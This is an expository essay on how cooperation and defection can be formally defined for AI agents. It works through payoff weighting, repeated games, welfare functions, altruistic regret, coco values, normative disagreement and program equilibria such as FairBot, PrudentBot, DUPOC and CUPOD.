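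This explains why people argue about such cases, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. For intermediate values of *p*, the players may agree about the risk, and the cautious one still counts as a defector. It's also unclear whose *p* an observer should use. If the observer uses the player's own estimate, an agent could escape the label by being badly informed, but if the observer uses the true probability, an agent could defect without having any way to know it.

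### Whose payoff counts for how much

So far, both players' payoffs have had equal weight. If the second player has half the weight of the first, mutual C has a weighted total of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. When the first player switches to D, the total rises to 5 + 0 = 5, so this standard example of defection no longer counts as defection. The second player's switch from mutual C to D still does, because it lowers the total from 4.5 to 2.5. The first player's switch stops counting as defection when the second player's weight falls below two thirds of the first's.

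The agents' preferences don't determine what it means to weight their payoffs equally. If an agent is indifferent between outcome B and a coin toss between A and C, then B's payoff must lie halfway between those of A and C. It can be 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the agent makes the same choices and accepts the same gambles either way. Halving the second player's payoffs to 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 therefore changes nothing about that player, but it halves that player's weight when the two players' payoffs are added.

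The definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, its inequalities compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. Two observers who use different scales will agree that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may disagree about whether anyone in it defected.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing different people's utility, which many economists have thought meaningless. He argues that people make such comparisons constantly, as when someone with a spare concert ticket tries to work out which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi suggests that we estimate how a person's situation and psychological makeup combine to determine their satisfaction, using psychological laws that are the same for everyone. These estimates are often wrong, especially about people from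 very different backgrounds, but that does not make them meaningless.

This defence is hard to extend to programs. It might work for two copies of one model with the same instructions, since Harsanyi's easiest case is individuals with identical utility functions. But a purchasing agent from one company and a scheduling agent from another may share no psychology on which to base a comparison of their utilities. The reward numbers used in training don't help either, because a developer can multiply all of an agent's rewards by ten without changing which behaviour earns the most.

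One common suggestion is to rescale every agent's payoffs so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. This gives equal weights in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but adding an action that nobody ever uses can change which moves count as defection. Suppose one outcome of the new action would give the second player a payoff of 10. That player's range doubles, its other payoffs are halved relative to the first player's, and leaving mutual C no longer counts as defection for the first player.

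Money is a better common unit when agents trade for firms that care about profit. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) assumes a currency that all the players value equally, since its agents pay one another, but many tasks have no such currency.

Turner doesn't claim to solve the problem. The weights might come from a perceived social agreement or from bargaining, and the definition identifies defections once somebody has supplied them. A critic in the online discussion objected that this leaves too much open, because a player accused of taking more than its share can answer that its own payoff should count for more. Turner answered that the definition is meant to describe and not to prescribe. That is a fair reply for a theorist. It is less help to a developer testing two agents, whose result may depend on a number that neither agent's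 behaviour reveals. (The developer must also decide who belongs in the sum, which matters when agents work together against outsiders.)

### Cooperation that pays for itself

The result about Nash equilibria raises a bigger difficulty. Two hunters who trust each other and both hunt stag can't defect, so in Turner's sense they aren't cooperating. This is reasonable if cooperation means restraint, since neither hunter gives anything up. But much of what people do to support cooperation makes restraint unnecessary.

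Repetition is one way to make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each plays C until the other plays D, then plays D forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described this strategy, now called GRIM, in comments on an early experiment and noted that it is an equilibrium when the number of rounds is indefinite. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, GRIM is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

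When the chance of another round is 0.4, each player expects a total of 5 from mutual C and about 5.67 from switching to D at once, but switching would cut the pair's combined payoff from 10 to about 6.33. Players who stay with C are passing up a defection, so under this definition they are cooperating. When the chance is 0.6, each player expects 7.5 from mutual C and 6.5 from switching, so there is no defection to pass up. The players make the same moves for the same mutual benefit in both cases, but they no longer count as cooperating at 0.6 because the relationship is more likely to last.

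An observer could avoid this by treating each round as a separate game, in which D always brings a personal gain. The answer then depends on where the observer draws the boundaries of the game. Program equilibrium, where the players are programs that read one another's source code, raises the same difficulty.

Contracts can also remove the incentive to defect. Willis and colleagues study agreements in which each player hands over a fixed share of its payoff. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each give half to the other, a player who leaves mutual C gets 2.5 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to defect. The contract they signed to secure mutual C therefore makes cooperation in Turner's sense impossible. Signing it wasn't cooperation in that sense either, because a player who refused would expect mutual D and a payoff of 1, so signing involved no sacrifice.

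### Attempts at repair

One possible repair for the exploitation case is to define the group's payoff as that of its worst-off member. A player who leaves mutual C then lowers the group's payoff from 3 to 0 and still counts as a defector, but an exploited player who switches to D raises it from 0 to 1 and does not. This fits ordinary judgement much better.

Finding the worst-off player requires a more demanding comparison between players than adding up their payoffs. As Harsanyi explains, a sum requires common units but no common zero, whereas finding the worst-off player requires comparing levels. Adding 10 to all of the first player's payoffs doesn't change any comparison of totals. But when the second player now leaves mutual C, the payoffs go from 13 and 3 to 10 and 5. The lowest payoff rises, so the betrayal no longer counts as a defection.

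Willis and colleagues apply the labels to actions rather than to departures from a profile. In what they call a social dilemma, the cooperative action must give the group a higher total than the alternative, whatever the others do; each player must sometimes do better by defecting; and everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Under this definition, C is still cooperative when the game is repeated, however likely another round is. But the first condition excludes the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, because hunting stag doesn't always raise the group's total. Against a hare hunter, hunting stag gives a total of 8, while hunting hare gives 14.

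*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with many steps, where cooperation comes in degrees. It counts a group as fully cooperating if its total reward matches that of agents trained to maximise the total. In one of the paper's games, agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and not at all in a patch that has been stripped. Agents trained on their own rewards kept the apples growing in groups of two to four, but quickly ate them all in groups of five to seven. Each agent kept the whole apple it picked and bore only a share of the later loss. Total reward can be used to detect this failure without deciding which apple was a defection, though a group of unskilled agents would also score badly.

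Another proposal from the online discussion drops the weighted total. Under it, a player defects when it benefits by breaking the plan its group expects, which avoids comparing payoffs. Turner objected that if the group expects nobody to take any of a resource, proposing an equal split would be a defection even though everybody gains. The proposer accepted this and answered that a sensible group would allow for such exceptions in its plan, which makes the definition depend on how well that plan is written.

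A simpler definition would drop the requirement that somebody could gain by defecting. *Translucent Players* (2014) describes cooperation in social dilemmas as playing one's part in the strategy profile with the highest total payoff instead of one's part in the Nash equilibrium, and considers only games where the two profiles differ. Without that restriction, two stag hunters would count as cooperating, and so would players held to mutual C by GRIM or by a contract.

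Turner's requirement of a forgone gain is still useful because it excludes benefits that are only by-products of selfish behavior. In a game where each player's selfish choice is also best for everyone, players who ignored one another completely would produce the highest total, but they would be cooperating only in the way that elephants cooperate with dung beetles. However, the requirement also excludes the stag hunters. Unlike the elephants, the hunters could have settled on hunting hare, which would have left both hunters worse off, but neither definition uses this difference.

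## Definitions based on better equilibria and degrees of concern for others

Under one proposed definition, players cooperate when they play a Nash equilibrium that is a Pareto improvement on another equilibrium of the same game. The stag hunters qualify, because each gets 9 and could have ended up with 7 in another equilibrium. The elephants and dung beetles don't qualify, because their selfish choices lead to a single outcome and there is no worse equilibrium to compare it with.

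The definition also covers coordination in common-payoff games, which Turner's definition excludes because no agent in them can gain at the group's expense. Suppose two coding agents must each choose data format A or B. Both get 2 if they match on A, 1 if they match on B, and 0 if they differ. Either match is an equilibrium, but A is better for both agents, so agents that settle on A are cooperating. Now suppose the robots at the door each get 1 if exactly one of them opens it and 0 otherwise. It makes no difference which robot opens it, but in another equilibrium each robot tosses its own coin and they succeed only half the time. Robots with a settled rule for who opens the door do better than that, so they are cooperating too.

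In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual D is the only equilibrium, so there is no better equilibrium to play. Under this definition, two players who understand the game and choose C for the sake of the joint result aren't cooperating, although this is about as clear a case of cooperation as game theory has. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) accepts this exception and argues that learning agents should reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium wherever one exists, meaning an equilibrium where no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. This is a modest demand, since agents only have to avoid missing easy gains for both.

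Repetition can turn mutual C into an equilibrium, and so can letting programs read one another's source code. If the chance of another round is 0.6, two players who follow GRIM are in an equilibrium that beats permanent D, so they count as cooperating. At 0.4, mutual C is no longer an equilibrium, so they don't. Turner's inequalities classify both cases the opposite way. Oddly, there is still an equilibrium at 0.4 that beats permanent D, in which the players take turns exploiting each other and play D forever if either breaks the pattern. The player exploited first expects a total of about 2.4 and the other about 6, compared with about 1.7 each under permanent D. At 0.4, the definition therefore counts alternating exploitation as cooperation, but not steady mutual C.

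*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) includes the one-shot game by dropping the requirement that nobody could gain by switching. The method starts with the most that each player could get if the other responded selfishly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because the selfish response to any move is D. The method then selects the strategy profile that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over these levels. Here that profile is mutual C, which gives each player a gain of 2. But either player could still get 5 by switching to D, so an agent needs some further reason to trust its partner.

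### Compatible agents and altruistic regret

Agents that learn as they play seldom hit an equilibrium exactly. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, allow for this with a margin, ε. They consider two agents that play the same game for *T* rounds, each knowing only its own payoffs. The agents are compatible if, with high probability and whatever their preferences, the one-round game has some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium σ* for which

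(1/*T*) Σₜ [*Gᵢ*(σ*) − *Gᵢ*(*aₜ*)] ≤ ε for both players *i*

Here *Gᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff and *aₜ* is the pair of actions in round *t*. Each player's average payoff must be no more than ε below its payoff in the equilibrium. If the coding agents match on format A in 95 of 100 rounds and fail to match in the other five, each averages 1.9, which is within 0.1 of its payoff in the best equilibrium. Agents that always match on B average 1, so they are not compatible when ε is 0.1.

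The definition requires only one suitable equilibrium. For example, a game might pay (2, 1) if both players choose the first player's favourite restaurant, (1, 2) if both choose the second player's, and nothing if they go to different places. A pair that always goes to the first player's favourite is compatible, even though the second player would get more in the other equilibrium. If the definition required that no Pareto-optimal equilibrium give either player more, both players would need about 2 each, which is impossible because the game never pays more than 3 in total.

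Loftin and colleagues call an equilibrium Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium is better for both players. Mutual defection qualifies in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is the only equilibrium, so two agents that always defect are perfectly compatible. Two agents that always cooperate are also perfectly compatible, because each gets 3, more than the equilibrium payoff of 1, so compatibility alone doesn't distinguish the two pairs.

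Loftin and colleagues also require consistency, which means that an agent does nearly as well as it would have done by always playing the best single action against its partner's actual moves. This creates a further problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because two agents that play C for 100 rounds are not consistent. Each could have had 5 per round by playing D. The test holds the partner's moves fixed, so it doesn't account for the retaliation that D might have provoked.

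Still, there is a good reason to ask for both consistency and compatibility. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, point out that consistent agents can settle into outcomes that are bad for both. But compatible agents might recognise one another by a handshake, a fixed sequence of opening moves, and if anyone gets a later step wrong, punish them for the rest of the game. A newcomer could work with them only by imitating them perfectly.

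Loftin and colleagues introduced altruistic regret to measure how well a newcomer does, and Çelikok and colleagues then applied it to AI assistants. It measures the partner's loss instead of the agent's own. The baseline is the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for them. An agent's altruistic regret is this baseline minus the partner's actual payoff, summed over all rounds. Çelikok and colleagues imagine a team leader, Alice, who repeatedly teaches an assistant to give feedback kindly. The assistant keeps sending curt messages when work is urgent, and Alice eventually abandons it. It may have completed every task, but Alice is worse off than she would have been with a colleague who had learned her preferences.

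In the restaurant game, each player's worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives that player a payoff of 1 per round. If the players fail to meet for ten rounds, each has an altruistic regret of 10. If the first player gets its own way in every round, its altruistic regret is 0, so the measure does not penalise an agent for taking the larger share.

An agent trained only to minimise altruistic regret would also learn to let others exploit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the baseline is 1, so a player whose partner exploits it and gets 5 has an altruistic regret of −4 per round, the best score in the game. Çelikok and colleagues expect that in practical tasks, what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too. That expectation seems reasonable for an assistant that works for Alice, but less so for one that bargains with a supplier on her behalf.

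### Cooperation as a matter of degree

Instead of sorting agents into cooperators and defectors, Baumann gives each one a parameter from 0 to 1. Player 1 maximises

α·*W* + (1 − α)·*V*₁

where *V*₁ is its own expected payoff and *W* is a welfare function, a rule that combines all the players' payoffs into one measure of how well the group does. Player 2 has a parameter β of its own. An agent at 0 ignores its partner's interests, and an agent at 1 cares only about the group's welfare. If *W* is the sum of the payoffs, the formula reduces to *V*₁ + α*V*₂, so α is simply the weight that player 1 puts on player 2's payoff.

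This definition works for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that cares enough about its partner will choose C. Against a partner who plays C, the agent values C at 3 + 3α and D at 5, so it chooses C if α is above 2/3. Against a partner who plays D, it values C at 5α and D at 1 + α, so it chooses C if α is above 1/4.

Between those two thresholds, for example at α = 1/2, an agent defects against a partner who cooperates and cooperates with one who defects. Two such agents compete over which of them gives way, although each cares half as much about the other as about itself. An observer who saw one of them play C and the other D might easily conclude that they had very different characters, even though both have the same α.

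Baumann suggests that an agent should estimate its partner's parameter, β, and set its own, α, to roughly the same value. This is a graded version of Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move. The agent starts with a probability for each value of β and updates these probabilities after every move. If it thinks all values are equally likely and its partner responds to an expected C with D, it can rule out any β above 2/3, which leaves an average of 1/3. But an agent that sets α to 1/3 will still choose C against a partner it expects to defect, so its partner can keep exploiting it. Baumann also suggests an alternative, which is to estimate β from the rewards the agent receives, and a long run of zeros might then correct the mistake. Either method can fail if the agents understand the situation differently, because one may mistake the other's attempt to help for defection.

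### Scoring how far two players' interests agree

Common-payoff games and constant-sum games seem to be the two ends of a scale on which every other game could be scored. Participants in an online discussion proposed several ways to score games with two players and two actions each, but these give different results even for familiar games.

One score is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the four cells of the matrix, which is 1 if their payoffs always rise and fall together and −1 if one's gain is always the other's loss. Another score adds up the most that each player could get in any cell and subtracts the highest total in a single cell. This score is 0 when both players can get their highest payoff in the same cell. A third score takes one player's strategy as given and rates how much the other player's choice helps that player, from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for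 the best.

| | Correlation | Gap | Helpfulness at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −0.69 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | −0.28 | 0 | 1 if both hunt stag, 0 if both hunt hare |
| Choice of data format | 1 | 0 | 1 for either match |

The correlation implies that the interests of two stag hunters conflict more than they agree, while the gap implies that they agree completely, like those of the two coding agents. The correlation is negative because of the two cells where one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, which count as much as the others even though neither is an equilibrium. The gap leaves out those cells, but it also misses the risk that makes the stag hunt difficult. It also depends on the scale of the payoffs, so multiplying them all by ten multiplies the gap by ten.

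Helpfulness measures what a player does, regardless of what that player wants. It can be 1 even in a constant-sum game, if one player deliberately loses. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to score the players' interests or their conduct. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* separates such factors by studying how the alignment of agents' interests and their individual and collective capabilities together affect welfare. Two hunters stuck on hare get 4 less in total than they could, as do two players stuck on mutual D, but conflicting interests explain only the second loss.

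### Splitting a game into a shared part and a competitive part

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) represents common and conflicting interests separately by splitting any two-player game into a team game and a zero-sum game. In the team game, both players get the average of their original payoffs. In the zero-sum game, each player gets half the difference between its own original payoff and the other's. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the highest payoff in the team game plus the payoff that player can guarantee itself in the zero-sum game.

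In their example, two hot-dog vendors must each choose between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

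The beach is better for each vendor whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there, and the first makes 300 and the second 100. In the team game, the averages are 80 and 220 in the top row and 340 and 200 in the bottom row. The highest average is 340, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. In the zero-sum game, the first vendor's halved differences are 40 and 20 in the top row and 260 and 100 in the bottom row. The first vendor does better in the bottom row, and the second can then hold the halved difference to 100 by going to the beach. The value is 340 + 100 = 440 for the first vendor and 340 − 100 = 240 for the second.

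To reach these amounts, the first vendor takes the beach and makes $600, the second takes the airport and makes $80, and the first pays the second $160. Each ends up $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach. Without the payment, the second vendor would be better off refusing this arrangement.

Kalai and Kalai assume that players can make binding agreements and transfer payoffs, and that a dollar is worth the same to each player. Under these assumptions, the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to solve, and *Cooperative Equilibrium* gives its coco value as (3, 3). The paper also describes a game in which players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop, and total payoffs grow enormously if they continue. In that game, no strategy profile yields the coco value unless one player can pay the other.

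The coco value can also justify a sacrifice. In an example from *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), one player can lose $1 so that the other gains $3. The coco value gives each player $1, so the first player should accept the loss in return for a payment of $2. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) extends the formula to any number of players, and *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) does the same for games that unfold over many steps.

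However, the value has a serious weakness as a definition of cooperation because it rewards the ability to do harm. Suppose the second player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains a third action, sabotage, which gives the first player −9 and the second −1 whatever the first player does. The best team payoff is still 3, but the second player can now guarantee an advantage of 4 in the zero-sum game, so the value changes from (3, 3) to (−1, 7). Both players still choose C, and the first pays the second 4 because of a threat that the second never carries out. Many people would call this extortion, even though the total payoff is as high as possible.

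### When agents disagree about what is fair

Baumann's parameters presuppose that the agents agree on a welfare function. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that disagree on one because different developers trained them separately. In the restaurant game, two agents that each insist on a different outcome as fair will go to different places and get nothing, because each is playing its part in a different Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

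Stastny and colleagues consider symmetric games like this relatively easy. If both agents can see the same coin toss, they can let it decide and get 1.5 each on average. Any impartial welfare function, one that ignores which player is which, supports this solution. They think the hard cases are asymmetric. Suppose the first restaurant gives payoffs of (4, 1) and the second gives (2, 2). Maximizing three well-known welfare functions now leads to different solutions.

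| Aim | Choice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | First restaurant | 4, 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Second restaurant | 2, 2 |
| Highest product of the payoffs | Coin toss | 3, 1.5 |

Impartiality can't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), but it can still rule out some outcomes. All three would favour (15, 10) over (1, 11), and Stastny and colleagues call (1, 11) uncooperative even if it is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

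Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a related coin-collecting game, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In asymmetric games, separately trained pairs did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they optimised the same welfare function, and much worse if they optimised different ones. In an asymmetric version of the coin game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at a fair division for defection and punished it.

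Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents need to be norm-adaptive, or able to follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version gives each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If the agent detects that its partner is following a different one, it picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that it can't explain in this way. In the repeated restaurant game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But others can take advantage of this flexibility. If one agent accepts either restaurant and its partner accepts only one, they will always end up at the partner's choice, so developers have a reason to make their agents stubborn. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead discuss which principles to adopt, though a stubborn agent could also refuse to compromise in that discussion.

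Another reply is that the asymmetry may not be real. If the units of each player's payoffs are arbitrary, we can halve the first player's payoffs, which turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (2, 1) and (1, 2). This is the symmetric game again, which a coin toss settles. The highest-product rule selects the coin toss in both versions because its result doesn't depend on the players' units.

If the payoffs are in dollars, the first player can object that 4 really is twice as much as 2. The players can then use Kalai and Kalai's solution, in which they go to the first restaurant and the first player pays the second 1.5. Each gets 2.5, which is better for both than (2, 2). But the players would first have to agree on whether their payoffs can be compared, because the payment works only if they can, and the coin toss is attractive if they can't.

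## Definitions based on source code: programs that prove things about each other

Agents have less need to compare payoffs if each can check in advance what the other will do. People can rarely do this, but a program's source code determines how it behaves, so another program can read the code and respond to it. Game theorists model this by having each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, though others had described similar games in the 1980s.

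This setting suggests defining an agent as cooperative if its code makes it choose C whenever it can verify that its partner will choose C too. This definition needs no theory of the agent's intentions, but it is hard to say what counts as verifying.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest check is to compare the text of the two programs. As Oesterheld (2018) explains in *Robust program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit the same program, which cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

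Suppose both players submit CliqueBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program compares the other's text with its own, finds that they match and plays C, so each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot plays D. The player who switched then gets at most 1, by also playing D. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

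Suppose one player adds a comment, a line for human readers that the computer ignores. The comparison fails, both programs play D, and each player gets 1. Either player could fix this by submitting the other's exact text, but if both did so at once, they would swap versions and their programs would defect again. Two developers would have to agree on every character of the text, and any later update to one copy would end the cooperation.

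Roughly stated, Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the amount that the others can't prevent it from getting (restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1. Mutual C and mutual D both meet the condition, and so does an arrangement in which one player always plays C and the other plays C only 40% of the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.2 and 4.2 respectively. A program equilibrium can therefore be cooperative, hostile or exploitative.

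Letting programs read each other's code changes how the earlier definitions classify the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If cooperating means playing an equilibrium that is better for both players than another one, two CliqueBots now qualify, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Under Turner's inequalities, the answer depends on what counts as a move. If the moves are the programs the players submit, neither player can defect, because no other program would earn more. If the moves are C and D, each program plays C when defecting would raise its payoff from 3 to 5.

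### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues want a program's cooperation to be robust, meaning that it doesn't depend on the two programs having identical code. They also want the program to be unexploitable, meaning that it never plays C against an opponent that plays D. CliqueBot is unexploitable but not robust.

The program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects if not. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms can also be used to prove facts about what a program will do. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

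The outcome is harder to work out when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each plays C only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual C and mutual D both look consistent. Barasz and colleagues show that the outcome is always mutual C. Their proof, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

According to Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove the statement "if this system can prove φ, then φ is true" for some sentence φ, then it can also prove φ itself. The system can therefore prove such statements only about sentences that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because a reliable system might be expected to prove them about every sentence, including false ones.

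To apply the theorem, let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable. If "A and B" were provable, each half would be provable too, so both programs would cooperate and "A and B" would be true. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, which uses only the two programs' code, so it can prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, it can also prove "A and B", so each FairBot finds the proof it needs and plays C.

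The argument may still look circular. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how the proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs will cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the proof system can also prove that this proof exists. Together with Ψ, that gives a proof that both programs will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs will cooperate. This is Ψ itself, so the reasoning has proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

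No similar argument leads to mutual D, because FairBot doesn't search for proofs of defection. The result also doesn't require the two FairBots to have identical source code. They can have different comments, programming languages and, within limits, proof systems.

### What to do with an unconditional cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with a program that plays C against everyone, because it can easily prove that the program will play C. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, since FairBot gets 3 when it could have had 5 at no risk by playing D. They compare this to someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus counts as playing C because it could have mutated into something worse but hasn't, but that gives the person no reason to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

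PrudentBot, designed to remove the flaw, cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot meet both conditions.

The second test needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against an always-defecting program because it can't find a proof that the program cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system could prove anything. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds this assumption for its second test.

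PrudentBot has to look at how its opponent would treat a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of their general type that considers only how its opponent treats it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator. FairBot and the unconditional cooperator both provably play C against such a program, so the program can't tell them apart. The helpful and indifferent lorry drivers in Norman's example pose the same problem.

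Whether PrudentBot is more cooperative than FairBot is debatable. By Turner's definition, switching from C to D against an unconditional cooperator is a defection. Barasz and colleagues defend playing D here by arguing that we are too tempted to think of such opponents as people. Their argument is convincing when the opponent is a virus, but less so when it is a simple AI agent that always plays C on behalf of a customer, because the customer bears the loss.

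No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Such an opponent would be odd, but because one could exist, a program's score always depends partly on which programs it meets.

### DUPOC and CUPOD

FairBot as described has no limit on how long it searches. Critch and colleagues study programs that look only at proofs of at most *k* characters and then have to act. One of them is DUPOC, which stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation" and is in effect a FairBot with a limited search:

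```
def DUPOC(k, opponent):
    if proof_found(k, "opponent plays C against DUPOC(k)"):
        return C
    return D
```

The other is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
def CUPOD(k, opponent):
    if proof_found(k, "opponent plays D against CUPOD(k)"):
        return D
    return C
```

The limit on proof length matters even against the simplest opponent, a program that always defects. If *k* is 10, CUPOD plays C, because no proof that the opponent defects fits in ten characters. If *k* is a billion, CUPOD finds a proof and plays D.

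CUPOD looks like the friendlier program. It plays D only if it finds proof that its opponent will too, so it never exploits anyone. DUPOC plays D unless it finds proof that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it. These rules suggest that two CUPODs would cooperate and two DUPOCs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DUPOCs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and the programs would defect.

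For large *k*, the opposite happens in both cases. Two DUPOCs cooperate for the same reason as two FairBots. A short enough proof that both will play C would make both play C, so such a proof exists by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two CUPODs search for proofs of defection, so the same argument with D in place of C shows that both defect.

When *k* is very small, neither program can find any proof, so two CUPODs cooperate by default and two DUPOCs defect by default. Giving the programs more time to search can therefore reverse the outcome in both pairs. A description such as "gives others the benefit of the doubt" fits CUPOD's code well, but it doesn't predict what CUPOD will do.

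DUPOC can also play D against a program that always cooperates, if that program's code is so tangled that a proof of its cooperation would be longer than *k*. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards developers for writing agents that others can check. But it also means that when DUPOC plays D, the opponent may be cooperative and DUPOC may simply have failed to find a short enough proof.

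### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would play D and CUPOD would play C against each other, but they couldn't prove it. CUPOD is DUPOC with the letters C and D swapped, but they doubted that an argument from symmetry was valid, because swapping the letters in the programs doesn't swap them inside the procedure that checks proofs.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the problem by specifying a proof system in which C and D stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but no axiom fixes which is which. Swapping C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

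Exchanging C and D everywhere swaps DUPOC and CUPOD and reverses their actions, so when the two play each other, CUPOD must play the opposite of whatever DUPOC plays. If DUPOC played C and CUPOD played D, CUPOD would be exploiting DUPOC. DUPOC is unexploitable, so it must play D while CUPOD plays C. In this proof system, the result holds for every *k*.

In this match, CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC plays D, and DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD plays C. Both statements are true, but neither program finds a proof within its limit. Each program's action depends on its own search failing, and proving that a search fails can take more characters than the search allows.

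The table gives the outcomes for large *k*, with the row program's action first.

| | Always C | Always D | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| **Always D** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

If each of the four programs plays every program once, including a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUPOC scores 12, the unconditional cooperator 9, the unconditional defector 8 and CUPOD 5. Part of DUPOC's lead comes from the 5 points it gets by playing D while CUPOD plays C.

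Duclaux and colleagues checked their framework in Lean 4, a programming language whose core program verifies every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. It includes a new proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, and it shows which matches remain undecided. One of these is between DUPOC and a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. That program does cooperate with DUPOC, but DUPOC can verify this only by proving that the program's search fails. Whether that proof fits within *k* characters depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

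Another open problem is how large *k* must be before two FairBots with limited searches cooperate. Levine (2026) raises it in *Math for AI Safety* and notes that the original argument for the limited version needs a repair before it can yield an explicit number. A program that tried every possible string in turn would take impossibly long to reach a proof of any real length. Critch and colleagues point out that programs can try the most promising proofs first, and that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if they started with the right one.

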